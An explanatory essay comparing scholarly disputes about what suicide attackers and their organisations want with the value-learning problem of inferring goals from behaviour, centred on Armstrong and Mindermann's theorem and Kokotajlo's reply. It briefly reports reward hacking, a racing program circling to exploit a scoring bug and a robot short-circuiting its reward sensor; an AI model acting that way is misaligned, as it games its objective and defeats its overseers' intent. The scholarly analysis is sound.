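# Inferring the goals of agents whose rationality is disputed: suicide attackers and value learning

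## The dispute over suicide attackers and the problem of inferring goals

A suicide attack is one in which the attacker dies, or expects to die, while killing others. The current wave began in Lebanon in the early 1980s. *Explaining Suicide Terrorism* (Crenshaw, 2007) recounts how the practice then spread to Sri Lanka, the Kurdish areas of Turkey, Chechnya and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict; how Al Qaeda made it transnational; and how the war in Iraq produced more suicide attacks than any earlier campaign. Researchers disagree about what the people behind these attacks want. They cannot settle the question from the attacks alone, because what an act reveals about an agent's goals depends on how well the agent pursues them. Researchers in value learning, a field of artificial intelligence in which machines are to learn what people want by watching what they do, have met the same problem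 and stated it mathematically.

Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, argues that organisations use suicide attacks to try to force democratic governments to withdraw troops from land the organisations regard as a national homeland. This is one version of the strategic model, the view that terrorist organisations choose violence because they expect it to serve their political goals. Abrahms (2008), in *What Terrorists Really Want*, rejects that model and holds that people use terrorism mainly to form close ties with fellow terrorists. Lankford (2014), in *Précis of The Myth of Martyrdom*, likens suicide attackers to people who commit other kinds of suicide, in which mental health problems, personal crises or hidden self-destructive urges play a major part. The anthropologist Scott Atran (2017) describes suicide attackers as "devoted actors" who defend sacred values,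 which they refuse to trade for material benefits.

An older argument about whether terrorists are simply disturbed underlies these positions. Kruglanski and Fishman (2006), in *The Psychology of Terrorism*, call the idea that they are disturbed the "syndrome" view and contrast it with a "tool" view, on which terrorism is a means that anyone might use. They found little support for the syndrome view. But the tool view leaves open what goal terrorism serves. It fits both Abrahms's recruit, who seeks comrades, and Pape's leaders, who seek a homeland.

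### What counts as a suicide attack

Pape distinguishes a narrow sense of "suicide attack", in which attackers kill themselves, from a broad one that also covers attackers who fully expect others to kill them. Baruch Goldstein, who shot Palestinians in Hebron in 1994 until he was killed, fits only the broad sense, because he had no escape plan and left his family a note indicating that he did not expect to return. Pape counts only narrow cases, partly because the attacker's expectation is clear in so few others.

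Other scholars define suicide attacks differently. Crenshaw, who reviewed thirteen books on the subject, found that the political scientist Mia Bloom counts only attacks that cannot succeed unless the attacker dies, while Ami Pedahzur requires only that the attacker have almost no chance of returning alive. Crenshaw points out that Pedahzur's definition would include the bodyguards who shot Indira Gandhi, since other guards killed them at once. The Madrid train bombings of 2004 are even harder to classify, because the bombers left their bombs on the trains and walked away, but most of them later blew themselves up when the police cornered them.

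Writers also disagree about whether to count attackers who did not act freely. The sociologist Diego Gambetta excludes attackers who were deceived or blackmailed, while the journalists Barbara Victor and Joyce Davis include people whom recruiters duped. After a 2005 bombing in Baghdad, a hotel guard said one of the drivers had been handcuffed to the steering wheel. If the guard was right, the driver's act is evidence of someone else's goals.

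Even sorting events into suicide attacks and other attacks often involves a judgement about what the attacker believed and whether the attacker acted by choice. Crenshaw asks how anyone can know what a perpetrator expects. Pape's narrow definition is easier to apply because it depends mostly on the manner of death, which investigators can often establish.

### Attackers, organisations and supporters

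The question "What do suicide attackers want?" combines questions about three different agents. Crenshaw asks separately why an organisation would find the tactic effective, why a community would support it and why an individual would carry it out.

An organisation may hope to coerce its adversary, or to win recruits, money and prestige at the expense of rival groups. Its supporters may want revenge, or a feeling of power after long humiliation. In Pedahzur's view, organisations deliberately cultivate public support for suicide attacks, so the supporters' wishes are not wholly independent of the organisation's. The attacker may act out of anger, despair, loyalty to comrades or family, or the hope of being honoured as a martyr. Crenshaw found no single profile of attackers, even within the same conflict.

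Pape's argument depends on distinguishing the attackers from the leaders who recruit and direct them. Even if many attackers are irrational or fanatical, Pape writes, the leaders are not. Pape borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's phrase "the rationality of irrationality" to explain how an act that makes no sense for the person who dies can still make sense for the organisation, because it persuades a democratic public that worse will follow. A bomber's derangement is therefore no evidence against the strategic model, nor can we infer from the leaders' calculations why a particular young man or woman volunteered.

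Arguments about deterrence have often drawn conclusions about one agent from facts about another. Trager's *Deterring Terrorism* collects statements by scholars and officials who gave deterrence little or no role, including this one from the Bush administration's National Security Strategy: "Traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy." Crenshaw reports the usual reason, which is that nobody can threaten a person who is willing to die. That reason applies to the attacker, but the leaders who stay behind may care a good deal about their own lives, money and territory, and threats to those could still deter them.

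Part of the dispute disappears once the attackers and the organisations that send them are treated as separate agents. Lankford writes about the attackers and Pape mainly about the organisations, so they could both be right. Atran's devoted actor is also compatible with an effective organisation, and Atran has written that terrorist groups generally achieve their policy objectives. Abrahms's disagreement with the strategic model is harder to resolve, because he denies that terrorists' behaviour fits political goals. *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, a 2009 reply by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, argues that a strategic view can explain the behaviour that puzzles Abrahms if one looks at what goes on inside each group, which would make even the organisation too coarse a unit.

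According to Crenshaw, the social theorist Jon Elster raises a more basic doubt. Attackers may not act on stable motives at all, and if they do, observers may be unable to identify them. The first possibility is more troubling because it would mean that individual attackers sometimes have no settled goal to find. Elster also thinks the organisers may be less rational than formal theories require.

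### Goal, belief or planning error

Suppose an organisation announces that it wants a foreign army to leave. It sends suicide attackers against that army for years, and the army stays. An observer can explain this in at least three ways.

The organisation may have an unusual goal, such as revenge, recruitment or comradeship, and may talk about the army because such organisations usually do. If so, the campaign may be serving its real goal well.

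Or the organisation may want what it says it wants but hold a false belief about how to get it. Crenshaw notes that Osama bin Laden often cited Lebanon, Somalia and the Soviet retreat from Afghanistan as encouraging precedents. Someone with an ordinary political aim who drew too strong a lesson from those retreats could start a hopeless campaign. *Terrorist Decision-Making*, an article in the journal *Perspectives on Terrorism*, describes the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a deliberate calculation of this kind that turned out to be mistaken.

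The remaining possibility is a planning error, in which the group has a political goal and adequate information but chooses or carries out its actions badly. Leaders may strike in anger, look only a few weeks ahead, or never compare violence with the alternatives. An organisation, unlike a single person, can also lose control of its members. The same article gives the example of Al-Qaeda in Iraq and connects the group's excessive public violence against other Sunni organisations with the difficulty of controlling operatives.

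The same ambiguity arises with individuals. One attacker may want to die. Another may want to live but believe that dying will free a country or lead to paradise, and a third may give in to pressure from a small group and do what they would have refused to do alone.

All these accounts can fit the same past behavior, but they imply different predictions when circumstances change. If it becomes obvious that the attacks are achieving nothing politically, a group that acted on a false belief has a reason to stop. The same evidence gives a group that wanted fellowship no reason to stop, and a group with poor planning may accept it and carry on anyway. If the army leaves, a group that wanted only that should stop, while a group held together by the struggle will probably look for another cause.

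Analysts who model future attacks have to make an assumption about how rational the attackers are. HSToday's *Where Will They Strike Next?*, an account of research by Bhashyam and Montibeller, reports that many analysts assume fully rational attackers who pursue their goals as efficiently as possible. The behavioural evidence points instead to "bounded rationality", in which limited information, thinking ability and time constrain attackers' choices. Bhashyam and Montibeller add that how much rationality to expect depends on whether the terrorist is a sympathiser, an active member or a suicide attacker.

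Policy depends on the diagnosis too. Abrahms lists three common strategies that assume the strategic model: refusing all concessions, so that terrorism gains nothing; appeasement, so that it has less left to gain; and promoting democracy, so that peaceful protest becomes the better option. If people join terrorist groups for company, none of these strategies addresses their motive. Lankford's diagnosis suggests suicide prevention. Atran's implies that offering money in exchange for a sacred value may harden resistance, while a symbolic gesture such as an apology might soften it.

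Even people who agree on why suicide attacks happen can disagree about how to respond. In a later book, *Dying to Win* (2005), Pape recommended that the United States withdraw from foreign military occupations because, in Pape's view, they provoke the attacks. Crenshaw uses the same logic to object that if weak groups attack because attacks make foreign powers retreat, then retreating rewards them and gives others a reason to attack.

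### Substantive and procedural rationality

Some of the confusion arises because "rational" has two meanings, which the economist Herbert Simon separated in a 1976 essay. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is "appropriate to the achievement of given goals" within the conditions and constraints the agent faces. Simon observes that rationality in this sense depends on the agent only through the agent's goals, and otherwise on the situation. Psychologists are more familiar with procedural rationality, which requires that an act result from appropriate deliberation, however it turns out.

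An act can be procedurally rational without being substantively rational, and vice versa. A leader who studies the precedents carefully and draws a reasonable but wrong conclusion has been procedurally rational, but has chosen an act that does not serve his goal. A leader who strikes in a fury and happens to get what he wanted has chosen an act that serves his goal without deliberating properly. A false belief can therefore spoil the result even when the reasoning is sound, whereas a planning error is a fault in the reasoning itself. An unusual goal need not violate either standard, because Simon's definitions take the goal as given.

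Abrahms uses the distinction in a footnote to *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), a study of whether terrorist groups get the policies they demand. He writes that the article tests substantive rationality, not procedural rationality. This limit is fair, and it answers the easy criticism that terrorism can fail in its aims and still be rational in the procedural sense. E-IR, a website on international relations, has published that argument, and nothing in the 2006 article rules it out.

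However, a substantive test requires knowing the goal an act was meant to serve. Abrahms assumes that the political aims terrorist groups announce are generally a stable and reliable guide to their real intentions. Without that assumption, a group with a record of political failure could just as well have been succeeding at something else.

### Value learning and the demonstrator of unknown rationality

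Programmers find it surprisingly hard to write down what they want a machine to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, in which a program that was supposed to race used a bug to get a high score by crashing round in circles, never finishing the course. Value learning is meant to avoid such accidents by having the machine work out the goal from people, for example by observing their behaviour.

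The *demonstrator* is the agent whose behaviour the machine observes, such as a woman who drives home every evening by the coast road although a tunnel would be quicker. Her *policy* is a full description of what she does in every situation, including the evenings when it rains or she is late. Her *reward function* describes what she wants by giving a numerical value to each action in each situation, and it might count both arriving early and seeing the sea. The *planner* is the rule, rational or not, that turns her reward function into her policy. A perfect planner would always pick the route with the highest total value, but human planners are imperfect because people forget things, act from habit and give too much weight to the immediate future.

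In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that researchers often want the machine to do more than copy this behaviour, either to do better than the human or to cope with surroundings in which nobody has shown it what to do. A government that wonders what an armed group will do after a troop withdrawal is in a similar position, because it has only seen the group act under occupation.

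To infer the reward function, the machine has to assume something about the planner. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator either chooses the best option or is *Boltzmann-rational*, choosing better options more often than worse ones, with otherwise random mistakes. But people make the same mistakes again and again. If the woman takes the coast road because she wrongly believes that the tunnel is closed, a program that assumes near-optimal choice will infer that she loves the sea, and each further evening will strengthen that inference. More observations do not solve the problem in general, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

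This scheme has two categories where the discussion of terrorism needed three, because false beliefs and planning errors both go into the planner, while goals go into the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss terrorism, and the political scientists do not write about reward functions, so applying the scheme to terrorism is an interpretation, not a result from either field. In 2006 Abrahms took terrorist groups' announced goals as their real ones and concluded that their violence was not strategically rational. In 2008 Abrahms instead took terrorists to be rational, describing them as "rational people", and concluded that their main goal was social. The scheme makes the difference between these arguments easier to see, since the mismatch between political aims and behaviour belongs in the planner under the 2006 argument and in the reward function under the 2008 one.

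Economists have long made the second of these moves, inferring what people want from what they choose, and call it revealed preference. Armstrong and Mindermann accept it as an approximation but warn against taking it too far, because a person who fails to reach an attainable goal did not necessarily want to fail. Similarly, an armed group whose attacks have united its members but failed to drive out a foreign army may have wanted the army to leave all along.

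## Proofs that behaviour alone does not fix an agent's goals

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even unlimited observation of such a group's behaviour would not be enough to show what the group wanted.

The demonstrator acts in an environment made up of situations. It has a limited set of actions, and the probability that a given action leads from one situation to another is known. Its policy selects one action in each situation. The observer knows both the environment and the policy perfectly, so it can predict everything the demonstrator will do and would learn nothing more by watching.

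The observer does not know what lies behind the policy. R is the reward function, whose values here lie between −1 and 1, and p is the planner, which must return a policy for every reward function. If p(R) is the observed policy π, the pair (p, R) is a *decomposition* of π. The reward function is *identified* if unlimited knowledge of the agent's behaviour, together with the observer's assumptions, leaves only one candidate.

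An observer who knows an organisation's whole policy has far more information than any student of terrorism. The policy covers situations that never arise, so the observer knows what the organisation would do if the army left tomorrow, if a mediator offered talks or if the leader died. Real attack records cover only a small part of one actual history, so if the whole policy does not identify the goal, the records will not either.

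### A one-line proof

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in Theorem 1 that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The theorem also establishes that for any planner and any policy it can produce, there is a reward function from which the planner produces that policy.

The first half holds because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the observed policy, which makes every reward function compatible with the behaviour. The second half is true by definition, since a planner can produce a policy only if some reward function makes it do so.

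Behaviour gives an observer no reason to exclude a planner that ignores what its owner wants, however contrived it may seem, because this planner predicts the behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. The premises needed here, which they call *normative assumptions*, specify what counts as a goal or as an error, and observation does not supply them.

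Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of other, much milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the best course of action unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a subtler change with the same effect, which gives the agent a bonus for being in certain situations and subtracts the discounted bonus it can expect in the next situation. Even unlimited data from a demonstrator with a known, near-optimal planner cannot reveal such bonuses. They do no harm as long as the environment stays the same, because the best policy does not change.

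Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that watching the demonstrator in many environments removes some of the remaining ambiguity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that this requires an observer who sees everything and is free to design new environments, and an agent that maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly. If the observer cannot assume the agent is optimal, extra environments need not help, because for any goal there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour in all of them.

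### An organisation that attacks when negotiation would work better

Suppose an organisation faces a foreign army and must either attack or negotiate. Attacking has a 10 per cent chance of bringing about a withdrawal, and negotiating has a 40 per cent chance. The organisation attacks. (Both the organisation and the numbers are invented.)

If a withdrawal is worth 1 to the organisation and anything else is worth 0, attacking is worth 0.1 and negotiating 0.4. The organisation gives up 0.3 by attacking. This is its *regret*, the value it loses under the true reward function by not acting optimally. All seven decompositions in the table predict the attack.

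| What the organisation wants | Value of attacking | Value of negotiating | How it chooses | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 0.1 | 0.4 | Adds 0.5 to the value of attacking, then takes the higher value | 0.3 |
| Withdrawal | 0.1 | 0.4 | Takes the lower value | 0.3 |
| Comradeship | 0.8 | 0.2 | Takes the higher value | 0 |
| Continued occupation | −0.1 | −0.4 | Takes the higher value | 0 |
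| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Attacks whatever the values are | 0 |
| To do whatever it does | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | 0 |
| Not to do whatever it does | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value | 1 |

The organisation in the top row overrates attacks. Adding 0.5 has the same effect here as believing that attacks succeed six times in ten. A leader might believe this after reading too much into the retreats from Lebanon and Somalia. The organisation that wants comradeship represents a simplified version of Abrahms's 2008 hypothesis.

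The organisation that wants the occupation to continue has exactly the opposite goal to the one in the top row. It may depend on donations that would stop if the army left. It attacks because negotiating might end the occupation, and it chooses perfectly given its goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann call decompositions like the last three "degenerate", and anyone can construct them for any policy. An *indifferent planner* returns the observed policy whatever the reward function, so a reward of zero for everything will do. A *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and it produces the observed policy from a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the demonstrator does and 0 to everything else. Putting a minus sign in front of both parts yields the bottom row, an organisation that hates every attack and gets every choice exactly wrong. (Armstrong and Mindermann put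 the regret of this pair at −1 per step, but by their own definition it is +1.)

Suppose a mediator appears, the chance that talks succeed rises to 90 per cent, and the organisation negotiates. This further behaviour looks like good evidence for the top row of the table, because an organisation that overrates attacks would compare 0.6 for attacks with 0.9 for talks and negotiate. The organisations that want comradeship or continued occupation, as the table describes them, would go on attacking.

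The new evidence excludes those decompositions but not the goals in them. Take an organisation that wants the occupation to continue, subtracts 0.5 from the value of attacking, and then chooses the option with the *lower* value. In the original case it compares −0.6 for attacking with −0.4 for negotiating, and attacks. With the mediator present it compares −0.6 with −0.9, and negotiates. It will match the organisation in the top row in every other situation too, because both the goal and the method of choosing are reversed. Most people would sensibly dismiss this organisation as absurd, but they would be relying on something other than its behaviour.

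Opposite goals can also fit the same behaviour without assuming an absurd planner. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Alternatively, Bob's confidence may have convinced her that he holds the one hand that beats hers, and she calls because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice is rational under either, given her estimate of what Bob holds. Examining her thought process might reveal which estimate she used, but only to someone who already knew how to interpret it.

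How strongly an attack supports one goal over another depends on how often the observer assumes the organisation picks the worse option. Suppose the observer considers only two goals, withdrawal and comradeship, and thinks them equally likely beforehand. If the organisation picks the worse option with probability e, an attack has probability e if the goal is withdrawal and 1 − e if the goal is comradeship. The attack then favours comradeship by nine to one if e is 0.1, but is no evidence for either goal if e is 0.5.

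The assumption matters more when attacks are repeated. If the organisation errs independently each time, as a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator does, ten attacks favour comradeship by about 3.5 billion to one. If its errors instead come from a false belief that it holds either throughout or not at all, ten attacks favour comradeship by nine to one, the same as one attack. A long, unsuccessful campaign is therefore overwhelming evidence of an unusual goal only if the observer has already ruled out persistent error.

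### What a wrong guess can cost

A machine that learns goals is supposed to act on them, so Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly it might do. They take their answer from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies the different problem of machines whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and registers the maximum reward. If every kind of fault is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

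Everitt and colleagues proved that in these conditions the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. A choice between two actions shows why. Suppose an envoy must accept or refuse a withdrawal on the organisation's behalf, and knows only how the organisation behaves. Accepting is worth 1 and refusing −1 if the organisation wants the occupation to end, and the values are reversed if it wants the occupation to continue. Whichever action the envoy chooses, the result may be −1 when 1 was available, a regret of 2.

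Tossing a fair coin earns 0 on average under either goal, so the expected regret is 1. The envoy cannot guarantee a lower expected regret. If the envoy accepts with probability q, the expected regret is 2(1 − q) when the organisation wants the withdrawal and 2q when it does not. These add up to 2, so one of them must be at least 1.

The general proof uses the same trick. Everitt and colleagues let rewards run from 0 to 1, pair each reward function R with its opposite, 1 − R, and choose the faults so that the machine observes the same thing in both cases. Over t steps, the true rewards that a policy earns in the two cases add up to t, so a policy that earns more in one case earns equally less in the other. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem that every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case if the set of possible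 goals is rich enough.

Armstrong and Mindermann's contribution here is modest. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted their paper, pointed out that an unknown planner plays much the same role as an unknown fault in the reward signal, and that the theorem carried over with little work. The reviewer advised them to emphasise this result less and their argument about simplicity more.

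The bound also describes only the worst case for someone trying to serve the demonstrator's goals. An analyst who only wants to predict the next attack can use a wrong decomposition without loss, as long as it predicts behaviour correctly in every situation. But real analysts do not know the whole policy, and they guess at goals partly to fill in the rest.

### Simplicity as a way out

Armstrong and Mindermann's most original claim is that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not rule out the degenerate decompositions, even though they seem contrived. Appealing to simplicity is the obvious objection, and it works against many similar theorems.

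They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Adding one instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, turns the shortest program that prints a given decomposition into one that prints the policy. So no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy.

Conversely, two short lines are enough to turn the shortest program for the policy into the indifferent planner with zero reward. One makes the planner ignore its input, and the other sets all rewards to zero. The greedy version needs only a search for the highest value and a rule that rewards whatever the policy does. All the degenerate decompositions, though they look contrived to us, are therefore close to the minimum possible length.

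Program length depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to give the right decomposition the code "0" and every other decomposition a very long code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages. They consider four conversions. Three turn a decomposition into one of the degenerate ones, and the fourth turns it into its own negative. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions adds more than c to the length of the shortest program. In such a language, each degenerate decomposition is at most c longer than the simplest decomposition, because it can be produced by converting the simplest one (Proposition 7).

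Proposition 8 is more disturbing, because it shows that a decomposition and its exact opposite always have nearly the same complexity. Suppose the reward function R is replaced by −R, and the planner by one that flips the sign of any reward function before using it. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged, and the change adds very little to the program. A preference for simplicity will therefore not do much to distinguish an organisation that wants the army out and overestimates how well attacks work from one that wants the army to stay and gets all its choices backwards.

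Other ways of measuring simplicity run into the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that penalising long running times does not solve it. The greedy planner has to consult the policy once for every available action, but a planner able to read the reward function's source code could detect that it contains the policy and run the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, does not help, because each degenerate decomposition makes one of the two very simple. If we require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, we can still construct a degenerate decomposition by using the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the other half.

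### What Armstrong and Mindermann only argue for

None of this shows that Occam's razor picks the wrong decomposition. The degenerate decompositions are close to the minimum complexity, but the right one might be just as close, or closer. To complete the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann need the decomposition that people would find reasonable to be much more complex than the degenerate ones. They don't prove this, but they state it as Conjecture 9 and give three arguments for it.

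One argument is that a reasonable decomposition has to contain a lot of detail. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods when they had just thought about those digits. A full decomposition has to specify how strong this bias is for each person and each product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also implies how much regret there is in every situation, whereas in a degenerate decomposition the amount is always the same.

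They also argue that a reasonable decomposition contains information that the policy does not. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Subjects in the same experiment have disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the verdict depends on who is judging and how the question is worded, the behaviour alone does not determine it.

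Armstrong's *toy model of preference bias and extra information* gives a numerical example. A person bids €40 for one kind of chocolate and €30 for the other, but hearing the auctioneer mention the number 60 or 0 beforehand moves the bid up or down by €10. The person may be prone to anchoring, or may be fully rational and enjoy, to the value of €10, naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The person may also prefer the other chocolate but be swayed by the words "sweet" and "sour" in the descriptions. Armstrong lists six combinations of preferences and biases that lead to the same bids, and picking one of them takes about two and a half bits of information that the bids do not contain.

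Armstrong argues that letting the person choose which number the auctioneer mentions would not settle which explanation is right. Someone who enjoys matching numbers should ask for 0 and enjoy paying less, while someone who knows about their own anchoring bias should ask for their true valuation. But whatever the result, another reward can always be added to make it fit a fully rational person. The added reward looks far-fetched only because we already assume a great deal about people, for instance that they want more money and are fairly good at getting it.

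The remaining argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and have not found one. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this is suggestive but not a proof.

NIPS's published reviews show that this step was controversial from the start. The submitted version contained a theorem that depended on an assumption about how complex human biases are once the policy is known. The reviewer who had doubted the novelty of the regret bound called this assumption strong and unjustified, but later found the authors' explanation of it convincing.

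### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the conjecture in a 2019 post, *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. Kokotajlo does not dispute that degenerate decompositions are nearly as simple as the simplest one, but suggests that the simplest one may be the sensible one. In that case, the shortest program for a person's behaviour already contains that person's real planner and reward function. The degenerate decompositions also contain them, inside the policy, but add a little extra code, so a search that starts with the shortest programs will find the sensible decomposition first.

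If Kokotajlo is right, the arguments for Conjecture 9 make the wrong comparison, because they need to show that the sensible decomposition is longer than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. Human biases are complicated, but so is human behaviour. The decomposition contains information that the policy lacks, but so does any particular way of generating the policy. The long history of failure to find the decomposition doesn't show that it is complex, since physicists have not finished finding the laws of nature either, and those may be simple.

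Kokotajlo emphasises a comparison with physics, where physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions. One can always write degenerate laws that ignore the initial conditions and list everything that happens, much as the indifferent planner ignores the reward. If such tricks defeated Occam's razor, they would defeat it in physics too, and few philosophers of science would accept that.

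Armstrong replied in the comments that physicists want to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding the policy. Splitting the policy into a planner and a reward function is a separate job. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, another of Armstrong's posts, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. The two theories make the same predictions, so for practical purposes we could use either. Two sets of preferences can also make identical predictions, but a machine that maximises the wrong one may do terrible things.

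Kokotajlo answered that physicists want to predict what will happen and also to know what would have happened if things had been different. Someone using degenerate laws would conclude that posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing, because those laws give the same events whatever the initial conditions. This is a fair point about physics, but it applies to inferring goals less well than Kokotajlo needs. The policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting already includes what the demonstrator would do in every situation, real or hypothetical. It leaves out what the demonstrator would do if they made no mistakes, a question that does not arise in physics.

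Armstrong then argued that a sensible decomposition should contain more information than a degenerate one, because it yields both the behaviour and a detailed account of the errors in it. He compared it to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures, which should be larger than a file that unpacks into one. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong needed to show. If the real planner and reward function generate the behaviour, the account of the errors requires no extra information. Armstrong granted that there might be a simple way to get from the behaviour to the errors, but he wanted someone to produce it, and he took the fact that nobody had as evidence against it.

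Kokotajlo was right that Conjecture 9 may be true but nobody has proved it. Kokotajlo's answer to Proposition 8 is less successful. Kokotajlo said that if a double negation could defeat Occam's razor here, it could do so anywhere, because every theory has another version with a pointless addition that cancels itself out. That version is always slightly longer, and similar complexity is very different from equal complexity.

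Small differences in complexity matter. Under the usual conversion from complexity to probability, each extra bit halves the probability, so a double negation that adds ten bits makes the reversed goal about a thousand times less likely. But this helps only if we know which version is the original. A program that maximises a benefit and a program that minimises a loss are about equally long and equally natural. Which one is shorter may depend on the programming language, and the demonstrator's behaviour is the same either way.

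Armstrong accepted that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate decompositions. But he argued that others almost as bad would take their place, and that by the time someone had excluded all of those, they would have written in the right answer by hand.

Kokotajlo suspected that Occam's razor might fall short for other reasons. One was that the simplest program for a person's behaviour will probably not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, so people would still have to argue about which parts of it count as goals. But Kokotajlo did not see a counterexample to the razor in a person who professes to care about the poor but gives little, conspicuously and to ineffective causes. We can keep the professed goal and add an excuse for each failing, or we can conclude that the person wants to *look* caring. Most of us find the second explanation simpler.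 Abrahms's 2008 argument similarly replaces a political goal and a string of excuses for failure with one social goal. Simplicity does seem to help in cases like these, but only because we compare a few explanations that we already find believable and leave out others, such as that the person hates being seen to give but is very bad at avoiding it.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Another critic, commenting as Veedrac, thought that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved something about mathematical functions, not about people. Veedrac wrote that even if simplicity cannot distinguish a pair of functions from its negative, it may still distinguish a physical person who competently seeks good outcomes from one who seeks bad outcomes with perfectly inverted competence.

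Armstrong's reply, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, argued that a person's preferences are an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the person. People all interpret one another in much the same way because evolution gave them the same capacity for empathy, so the interpretation feels like plain observation. Armstrong argued that a superintelligent machine without that capacity could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude, without being wrong, that they were fully rational.

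The critic found this hard to accept, and compared preferences to temperature. It is arbitrary whether a scale gives hotter things higher or lower numbers, but some things really are hotter than others. In the same way, the critic argued, a person really does like happiness more than agony, whatever numbers a model assigns. Armstrong still denied that an outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in us, and thought it was enough that we can find them in ourselves.

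This disagreement matters for the invented organisation. If the critic is right that preferences are real states of people's minds, then there is a right answer about what the attackers or their leaders want, and the theorem shows only that behaviour alone is not enough to find it. If Armstrong is right, two analysts could know everything about the organisation and still disagree about its goals without either making a factual error. The theorem is compatible with both views, but the critic's is easier to accept for a single bomber than for the group that sent the bomber, because an organisation has no feelings of its own.

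One commenter on Kokotajlo's post thought that everybody had overlooked the most obvious evidence, which is what people say about their own goals and failings. People say that they would exercise if they were more rational, and they insist that they do want things, which fits poorly with a reward function of zero. Armstrong replied that a remark is one more act, and that we can't treat it as evidence of what people want without an assumption about when they tell the truth. Even if the organisation in the example announced every day that it wants the army to leave, each goal in the table would be compatible with that announcement, given a suitable planner, because the announcements are part of its policy.

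## Assumptions and extra data that make goals recoverable

People constantly infer one another's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so people must share some normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple assumptions, together with enough data, would determine the rest. An observer can also collect information that the policy doesn't contain, such as what the demonstrator believes or how it reaches its decisions.

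### Interpreting people charitably

The philosopher Donald Davidson explained actions by pairing a belief with a desire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, a person flips a switch because they want light and believe the switch will provide it. Flipping the switch also alerts a prowler in the bushes, which the person did not intend. Similarly, an attack may both frighten a government and unite the attackers' comrades, but these effects do not show which of them anyone wanted.

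Davidson held that we can ascribe beliefs and desires to people only by fitting them into a largely rational pattern. To explain how people can still be irrational, he suggested that a mind can have weakly separated parts, so that a desire in one part causes a belief in another without being a reason for it. The idea of separate parts is easier to accept for an organisation, which really does have parts with different aims.

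In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. These facts include the state of every particle in Karl's body and what causes what, so they go far beyond his policy. Lewis thought the observer would still need principles from our common-sense theory of persons. Under one of these, the Rationalization Principle, the observer should attribute to Karl beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis wanted to spell this out as maximising expected utility.

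Another is the *principle of charity*, under which we represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and wanting what he ought to want. "Ought" here means "ought in our opinion", which Lewis defended by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" But Karl need not agree with us about everything. In Lewis's refined version, Karl's beliefs should be roughly what our way of learning would have produced from his evidence, and his desires roughly what our basic values would have produced given those beliefs. So we should expect him to make the mistakes we would have made in his place.

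Charity easily rules out the interpretation that the organisation hates every attack and gets every choice wrong. Lewis's account also rules out the interpretation that it wants nothing and attacks anyway. He argued that a set of beliefs and desires must more or less obey the common-sense principles to count as beliefs and desires at all. On that view, a reward function of zero doesn't count as a theory of what somebody wants. This doesn't refute the theorem, because Lewis's definition is itself a normative assumption, though one that most people already accept.

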